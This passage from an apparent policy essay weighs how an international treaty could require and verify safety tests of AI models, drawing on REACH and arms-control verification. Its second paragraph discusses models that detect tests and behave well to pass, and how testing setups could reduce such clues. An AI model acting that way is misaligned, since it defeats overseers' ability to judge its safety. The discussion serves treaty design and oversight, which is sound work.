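The remedy is to keep the list in an annex that the agency can change, as Article XIII does with its methods. The draft treaty also lets the Director-General make urgent changes to its computing limits immediately, but the changes lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. A similar procedure for tests would let the agency respond to a new danger without giving it unlimited power to block a member's models. States would still complain, sometimes justifiably, that they had passed one test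 only to face another. Scores from different versions of the list would also be hard to compare, so the agency should run old and new tests side by side for a while.

Models that behave differently when tested are harder to deal with. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and half of those detect the test and behave well enough to pass. If all the safe models pass too, the treaty approves 90 models, of which 10 are dangerous. That is half as many dangerous models as with no tests, but governments might trust those 10 more because they had passed. Having the agency run the tests doesn't solve this, and could make it worse if a model can distinguish the agency's premises from its usual surroundings. Running the tests inside the developer's ordinary systems, under supervision, would probably give fewer clues. A failure would still be much stronger evidence of danger than a pass would be of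 safety.

REACH most directly supports the objection that states will make only the minimum effort, since companies filed what they had to and often little more. A state could run all ten required tests on an AI model with crude tools and report ten low scores. The agency's retests can catch this. If the agency scores one model well above the state's result, that may be luck or a difference in skill. If this happens with eight models out of ten, the state isn't trying, and the agency should retest all the state's models until the gap closes. This depends on the agency having better testers than the states, which it may not if AI companies pay far more.

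### If the leading states stay out

None of this binds a state that refuses to join. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the September call when Stanciuc listed its signatories. Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, but the United States, China and India did not.

Arms control gives some reason for pessimism about combining broad membership with strong inspections in one treaty. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification. START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored about 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored about 19. The exact scores depend on weights the researchers chose, but the difference is large. They conclude that treaties with many members tend to have weaker verification even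 when the weapons are equally dangerous. They expect reporting duties and checks triggered by specific events to carry over to AI more easily than deep access to systems.

If they are right, governments would accept the first five clauses more readily than the sixth. The resulting treaty could deal with State A but not with State B. A separate agreement between the United States and China might support stronger inspections, as START I did.

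Other countries could also require the tests for access to their markets. REACH applies to imports, and CIRS Group reports that importers and the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers now account for 81% of company roles in the registration system. Foreign producers file because they want European customers, whether or not their own governments like the rule. American AI developers might do the same. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the Paris Declaration, although their government didn't. But software doesn't pass through ports where inspectors can stop it, so importing countries would have to act against the companies that sell or host the model.
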